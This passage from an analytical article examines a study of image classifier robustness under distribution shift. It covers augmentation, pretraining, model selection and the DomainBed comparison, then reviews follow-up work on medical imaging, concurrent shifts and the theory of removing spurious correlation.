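The Camelyon17 result is not obvious, because hospitals stain their samples differently and so the colours do vary. Wiles and colleagues suggest that a network wastes capacity when it learns to ignore changes that do not occur in the real data. Random jitter may produce colours that no laboratory would, or it may hide colour differences that help to identify tumour cells. The study does not test either explanation.

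RandAugment normally applies three operations chosen at random from 16. To find out which ones matter, the researchers tested each operation separately under unseen data shift, randomly either applying it or leaving the image unchanged. None gave a strong improvement on every dataset. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam. The "color" operation helped on most datasets but hurt on Camelyon17.

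RandAugment, AugMix and AutoAugment combine many operations, so a useful one often comes with a harmful one. This helps explain why they were less reliable than ImageNet augmentation. Augmentation could still be among the best methods on Camelyon17, even though colour jitter hurt performance there, because other operations can provide the benefit.

The choice of label also affects accuracy. In the main dSprites experiment, networks predicted shape and were tested on an unseen colour. In the reverse task, they predicted colour and were tested on an unseen shape, and every method achieved almost perfect accuracy.

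This is probably because the colour of a dSprites shape is visible in any one of its pixels, whatever its outline. Recognising a shape requires combining many pixels, and a network may learn to do this in a way that depends on the colour channels it has seen. Both tasks use the same pictures and the same kind of shift, so the dataset and the type of shift are not enough to predict whether ordinary training will fail.

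### Noisy labels and smaller datasets

Wiles and colleagues also varied two conditions that often cause problems in practice. They tested both under low-data drift, so the results do not show how these conditions would affect performance under a spurious correlation.

In the label-noise test, the researchers fixed $N$ at 10 and replaced a growing share of the training labels at random. The relative performance of the methods stayed reasonably consistent. Resampling makes this test demanding because it repeats the rare pictures. If half of all draws come from the 10 rare pictures, as in the released code's default, a wrong label on one of them affects 5% of the training examples the network sees. Uniform random noise does not reproduce real annotators' tendency to make more mistakes on difficult pictures.

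To test the effect of dataset size, the researchers reduced the total number of training pictures while keeping the rare ones at 0.1% of the total. At that rate, a set of 10,000 pictures contains 10 rare ones and a set of 1,000 contains one. Pretraining and learned augmentation consistently helped, but heuristic (hand-chosen) augmentation did badly on small datasets. Nabiev attributes this to too much added randomness. The result matters for medical imaging, where data are often scarce and heuristic augmentation might seem an easy substitute for more.

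### Four practical tips

The study's first tip is to use heuristic augmentation if it imitates part of the real variation in the pictures. ImageNet augmentation generally improved performance under all three shifts, which supports trying it early. The RandAugment experiment shows why imitating the real variation matters, but the researchers know of no way to choose the right operations without trying many combinations.

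The second tip is to learn the augmentation if hand-chosen augmentations do not help. The best evidence is that CycleGAN succeeded under spurious correlation and made smaller gains under the other shifts. The method needs attribute labels, so a hospital that suspects a spurious correlation but does not know its source could not use it in this form.

The third tip is to use pretraining. The researchers report that it could improve performance dramatically on the four simpler datasets but not on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, so the evidence for it is weakest on the two datasets that most resemble practical applications. They tested only supervised pretraining on ImageNet, whose everyday photographs look very different from the stained cells in Camelyon17, and left self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, for later work.

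The paper's last tip is to expect only limited improvements from more complex approaches. DANN was generally the best of these, but the domain generalisation algorithms rarely did much better than heuristic augmentation. JTT and BN-Adapt did not consistently beat the baselines.

Based on these findings, Nabiev recommends starting with a good pretrained representation, then making sure that the training data cover enough combinations of attributes, and only then considering extra invariance constraints. That order fits the average results better than the results on individual datasets. On Camelyon17, for example, DANN, unlike pretraining, was among the best methods for an unseen hospital. Wiles and colleagues conclude that nobody can choose the best method from the dataset alone, and recommend testing methods under the conditions in which people will use them.

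### The code release

DeepMind created a public repository for the study's code in March 2022. The *distribution shift framework* lets users choose a dataset, a label, a nuisance attribute and one of the three shifts, and add label noise or limit the size of the dataset. It includes only part of the study:

| | Included | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | ERM, IRM, DeepCORAL, DANN, SagNet, BN-Adapt, JTT, domain MixUp | CycleGAN, β-VAE |
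| Network designs | ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNet101, MLP | ViT |
| Datasets | dSprites, SmallNORB, Shapes3D | MPI3D, Camelyon17, iWildCam |

Users can also load their own pretrained networks. According to the project's README, the repository will include more methods, models and datasets from the paper, as well as the raw results of all the experiments.

There is little sign that DeepMind has continued the work. RepositoryStats' *google-deepmind / distribution_shift_framework* showed three commits to the main branch by December 2024, the last one two years earlier. Twelve proposed changes were open, and the maintainers had never merged any. The *distribution shift framework* README still lists the missing parts and the raw results as future additions.

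Outside researchers can use the released code to run new tests on three of the simpler datasets, but not to reproduce CycleGAN's lead under spurious correlation or the exceptions on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Without the raw results, they also cannot recalculate the averages with more weight on the two real-world datasets.

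## Whether the conclusions hold

Wiles and colleagues write in their abstract that, unlike an earlier comparison, they found progress over ERM. That comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz of Facebook AI Research, introduced DomainBed, a common test bed for domain generalisation algorithms. These algorithms learn from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, and then have to work on a domain missing from training.

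Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight such algorithms on seven datasets. They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters per algorithm and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

### Two different baselines

On five of DomainBed's seven datasets, every method, including ERM, started from a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained on augmented images, with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grey. The other two datasets contain handwritten digits, and for those the researchers used a small network without pretraining or augmentation. They list the larger network and the strong augmentation among the likely reasons their ERM outperformed previously published results.

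The baseline in the 2021 study has neither ingredient. When Wiles and colleagues add pretraining or augmentation, they count the gain as progress over ERM, whereas in DomainBed the same gain is already part of ERM's score. On the algorithms that both teams tested, their findings are close. Wiles and colleagues found that domain generalisation algorithms rarely did much better than heuristic augmentation, and the DomainBed averages hardly differ:

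| Method | Average, chosen on training domains | Average, chosen on test domain | Colored MNIST, chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 69.0% | 51.9% | 58.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |

The dispute is therefore mostly about what to call ERM. Some of the 2021 findings go beyond DomainBed. DomainBed included no learned augmentation method like CycleGAN, only one of its datasets, Colored MNIST, was built around a spurious correlation, and its averages mainly concern unseen domains.

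Wiles and colleagues tested pretraining, augmentation and DANN separately, so the gains they found from DANN apply to networks trained from scratch. Their 2021 study leaves open whether DANN also helps networks that already have pretraining and augmentation. In DomainBed, where most networks had both, DANN scored slightly below ERM.

### How the researchers chose their models

Researchers usually train each method with several settings and report the model that does best on a validation set, kept separate from the training examples. When the training and test data differ, they must decide whether the validation set should resemble the training data or the test data.

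The two versions of the 2021 study give different accounts of how models were chosen. In the preprint, Wiles and colleagues say they used an "in-distribution validation set", a part of the training data. In the ICLR version, they say the validation set "matches the distribution of the test set". Both versions make an exception for unseen data shift on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where the validation pictures came from hospitals or camera locations that were in neither the training nor the test data.

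Colored MNIST shows how much this can matter. Its digits are red or blue, and each has one of two labels. A digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time in every domain, while its colour agrees 10%, 30% or 90% of the time, depending on the domain. If a model trains on equal amounts of data from the 10% and 30% domains, a rule that predicts the opposite of the label colour suggests is right 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. That averages 80%, so the rule beats shape on a validation set with the same mix. In the 90% domain, the rule is right only 10% of the time, while shape is still right 75% of the time.

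IRM was meant to find the stable rule. On Colored MNIST, it had no advantage over ERM when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models using the training domains, but it beat ERM by almost 12 points when they chose models using the test domain. They call the second procedure an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, because someone facing an unknown shift has no test-domain data. To limit its influence, they let each algorithm use the test-domain validation set only 20 times and ruled out early stopping.

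Wiles and colleagues used early stopping based on validation accuracy. If the ICLR description is correct, pictures resembling the test data influenced both the settings and the length of training. The accuracies would then be higher than a user with only biased data could expect. The weak results of the domain generalisation algorithms would be more convincing, because these methods did not outperform the others even with the kind of help that IRM needed in DomainBed.

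CycleGAN's lead under spurious correlation is harder to interpret. CycleGAN had 12 possible combinations of settings and the baseline had three, so CycleGAN could get more attempts, which help more when the validation set resembles the test set. If the preprint is correct, the researchers instead chose models on data where a classifier that used only the nuisance attribute would have looked nearly perfect, and CycleGAN's lead would be more impressive.

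Wiles and colleagues compared validation pictures from the training distribution with validation pictures from new places, but only for unseen data shift on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. The ranking of the methods stayed similar. Pictures from new places gave slightly better results on Camelyon17, and pictures from the training distribution gave better results on iWildCam. The similar rankings are reassuring for those two datasets, but they don't settle whether the choice of validation set matters under spurious correlation. Even the new places were not the ones in the test set.

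### Learned augmentation on medical images

Five of the study's seven authors later followed their own advice to learn the augmentation. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues used a diffusion model, which creates new images from random noise, instead of CycleGAN, which redraws existing ones. They trained it on labelled images and, where available, unlabelled ones, then generated images with a chosen diagnosis and, in some versions, a chosen hospital or patient group. Each diagnosis was as common as in the real data, but every hospital or group appeared equally often. They trained a classifier on the real and generated images together.

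Camelyon17 allows the closest comparison with the 2021 study. The diffusion model was trained on labelled images and 1.8 million unlabelled ones, all from the three training hospitals. Combining its generated images with colour augmentation raised accuracy at the unseen test hospital by 7.7 percentage points over a baseline without augmentation.

The journal version, *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024), instead reports a relative improvement of 48.5% over the baseline and 3.2% over colour augmentation alone. A gain of 7.7 points cannot be 48.5% of the baseline's accuracy, because the baseline would then have scored about 16%, when guessing gives 50%. The two figures are consistent if 48.5% is the relative fall in the error rate, from about 16% to 8%. Otherwise the baseline result must have changed between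 the versions.

If both journal percentages use the same measure, colour augmentation alone accounted for at least nine tenths of the improvement on either reading, so the diffusion model's own contribution was modest when labelled data were plentiful. The result also conflicts with the 2021 finding that colour jitter reduced accuracy on Camelyon17. The effect of colour augmentation may depend on exactly how the colours change or on the rest of the training procedure.

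Generated images helped more when labelled examples from some hospitals were scarce. They also helped on chest X-rays, where Ktena and colleagues trained on 201,055 images from one collection and tested on 17,723 from another, which differed in its patients and in how the images were taken. The average AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks patients with a condition above those without it, rose by 5.2%, and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. The baseline was a network pretrained on a large image collection, so learned augmentation can improve on pretraining. The 2021 study did not make this comparison.

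The largest gain came from skin images. The researchers trained the classifier on cases from the United States, including at most 100 images from the less common sex, and tested it on 6,639 images from Australia. Its sensitivity to high-risk conditions (the share of such cases it detected) rose by 63.5%. However, the diffusion model had also trained on unlabelled images from the Australian collection, so the test population was not entirely new to the system, whereas under unseen data shift it would be. The sex that was rare in training was also the more common one in the Australian test data, so the shortage especially harmed the baseline's performance.

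Any learned augmentation can alter the feature that determines the label. To check for this, Ktena and colleagues asked dermatologists to diagnose generated skin images. The dermatologists considered only half of the images good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis was right 56.0% of the time on generated images, compared with 54.0% on real images of the same conditions, so the usable images seem to have shown the intended conditions about as clearly as real ones.

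The researchers trained the classifiers in all these experiments with ERM. They explained in the preprint that no single method consistently outperforms ERM under distribution shifts, citing the 2021 study. That claim is compatible with the study's results, but it is much closer to DomainBed's conclusion than the study's own abstract is.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that medical image classifiers can use signs of a patient's demographic group as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Removing these shortcuts made classifiers fairer on data like their training data without reducing overall performance, but the improvement in fairness did not carry over to shifted data. A fairness correction that works at one hospital may therefore fail at another.

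### Several shifts at once

In January 2025, Jeon, Choi and colleagues published *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, which extended the DeepMind framework to combinations of shifts. For example, they tied an object's shape to its colour in the training data and also left out some background colours. They tested the three single shifts and all four combinations on five datasets. They also used three datasets with natural shifts: iWildCam, Camelyon17 and fMoW (satellite images). They compared 26 methods and trained more than 100,000 models.

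For the five controlled datasets, "A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift" uses validation data with the same distribution as the training data to choose settings. Its results on these datasets therefore don't depend on access to pictures that resemble the test set, which avoids the uncertainty about model selection in the 2021 study.

The table gives average accuracy for some of the methods, all of which use a ResNet18 except ViT. L2D learns to produce pictures in new styles, and ADA adds adversarially altered pictures to the training data, an approach close to the DeepMind group's earlier work.

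| Method | Controlled shifts, from scratch | Controlled shifts, pretrained | Natural shifts, from scratch | Natural shifts, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| ViT | 49.6% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 70.9% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |
| L2D | 66.4% | 82.6% | 52.7% | 68.2% |
| ADA | 63.0% | 80.2% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
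| IRM | 59.8% | 80.3% | 39.5% | 57.9% |

Pretraining held up best. It raised the average of every method they trained, on both controlled and natural shifts, and added 19 points to the plain ResNet18 on the controlled datasets. The gain on natural shifts is encouraging because Wiles and colleagues had found pretraining unhelpful in several tests on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. However, an average over three datasets can hide a failure on one.

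The conclusion about heuristic augmentation also held up, except on natural shifts when the networks were trained from scratch. In that case all four augmentation methods did worse than the plain ResNet18, though they did better when the networks were pretrained. The advice to try augmentation first is therefore safer for someone who also uses a pretrained network.

Among pretrained networks on the controlled datasets, no specialised algorithm beat the plain ResNet18 by more than 1.1 points, which is almost exactly DomainBed's result. On natural shifts, some of these algorithms gained much more, with ADA ahead by eight points. AutoAugment did slightly better than ADA, and simply switching to a ViT gave the highest score.

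Jeon and colleagues also found that a method that helped under one shift tended to help under the others, even if it was designed for only one. This is compatible with the 2021 finding that the best method depends on the shift, because a method can help under every shift without being the best under any of them. Jeon and colleagues also did not test CycleGAN or DANN, whose results varied most clearly between shifts in the earlier study. No independent study on this scale has yet tested CycleGAN's lead under spurious correlation.

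Combined shifts were harder than single ones on average. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, harder even than low-data drift and unseen data shift combined, and adding another shift to it barely lowered accuracy further. This ranking comes mainly from dSprites and CelebA, where the researchers could keep the training sets equal in size.

Earlier attempts to classify shifts also singled out spurious correlation. *OoD-Bench* (Ye et al., 2022) sorted existing benchmarks by how much spurious correlation and how much change of domain they contain. According to Jeon and colleagues' summary of the result, most algorithms remained vulnerable to spurious correlation. *Change is Hard* (Yang et al., 2023) used four categories: spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, attribute values missing from training, and class imbalance, in which some labels are rare. The DeepMind framework has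 no separate category for class imbalance.

### Larger pretrained models

Jeon and colleagues also tested seven vision-language models, including CLIP and GPT-4o, without training them on the tasks. These models averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets but only 32.2% on the natural ones. On Camelyon17, both versions of CLIP scored 50.0%, the same as guessing. LLaVA-1.5's score on dSprites ranged from 49% to 86% depending on how the question was worded. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores themselves don't show what current systems can do.

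The contrast between datasets also matters when interpreting newer models' scores. CLIP scored about 98% on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, but it was trained on pictures from the internet and has probably seen many similar ones. Its high score may therefore reflect familiar test data rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar data. Jeon and colleagues likewise conclude that performance depends heavily on what the models saw in training.

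The same ambiguity affects ImageNet pretraining in the 2021 study, though to a lesser degree, because a colour missing from the training set may be common in ImageNet's photographs. Unseen data shift means, by definition, that a value never occurred in training, and this becomes harder to verify as the pretraining data grow.

### When a spurious correlation can be removed

More pretraining data does not tell a model which of two correlated attributes it should use. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied when any method could work this out from the training data. In their model, an example has $d$ features, and the label depends on $k$ directions among them in the same way everywhere. The remaining directions are spurious. The data come from several environments, such as hospitals, and in the simplest case the spurious features in environment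 $e$ are

$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\, Y + \eta^{(e)}$$

where $Y$ is the label, $\eta^{(e)}$ is random noise and $\mu^{(e)}$ gives the strength and direction of the spurious link. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, no amount of data can reveal which features are spurious, because their link to the label is just as stable as the real one. If it varies enough, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

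$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments and $\gamma$ measures how much the spurious link differs between them. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data required. A few hospitals with different biases can therefore be more useful than many hospitals that share one. The formula assumes linear relationships and normally distributed data, and the variation between environments must affect every spurious direction.

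Even with enough data, finding the stable features may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which an exhaustive search finds these features, but any fast algorithm that found them would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. The result is worst-case and depends on that assumption, so it does not show that ordinary image classifiers face the same obstacle.

The theory may partly explain why IRM and similar algorithms gained little under spurious correlation in the 2021 study. The study treated each value of the nuisance attribute, such as color, as an environment. When nearly every red shape is an ellipse and nearly every green one is a heart, comparing red pictures with green ones reveals little about which features predict shape reliably.

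Zhou and colleagues also ran experiments on real photographs from Waterbirds, a dataset where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. With a strong bias shared by all environments, ERM reached 68%, IRM 74% and GroupDRO, which gives more weight to groups with high error, 79%. When the researchers removed the shared bias, the scores rose to 84%, 86% and 87%. Removing the bias improved ERM's score by 16 points, more than switching to either algorithm did, and the algorithms then beat ERM by only 2 and 3 points. But removing the shared bias also weakens the correlation between background and bird type, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of diversity.

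In a small-data test on Colored MNIST with 500 training pictures, ERM scored 69.0% on shifted data, IRM scored 72.0%, and a classifier trained on grey versions of the pictures scored 82.0%. With 2,000 pictures, the scores were 90.0%, 91.0% and 93.0%. Removing colour by hand worked better than IRM at both sizes, but it requires someone to know that colour is the problem, whereas IRM is meant to learn this from the data.
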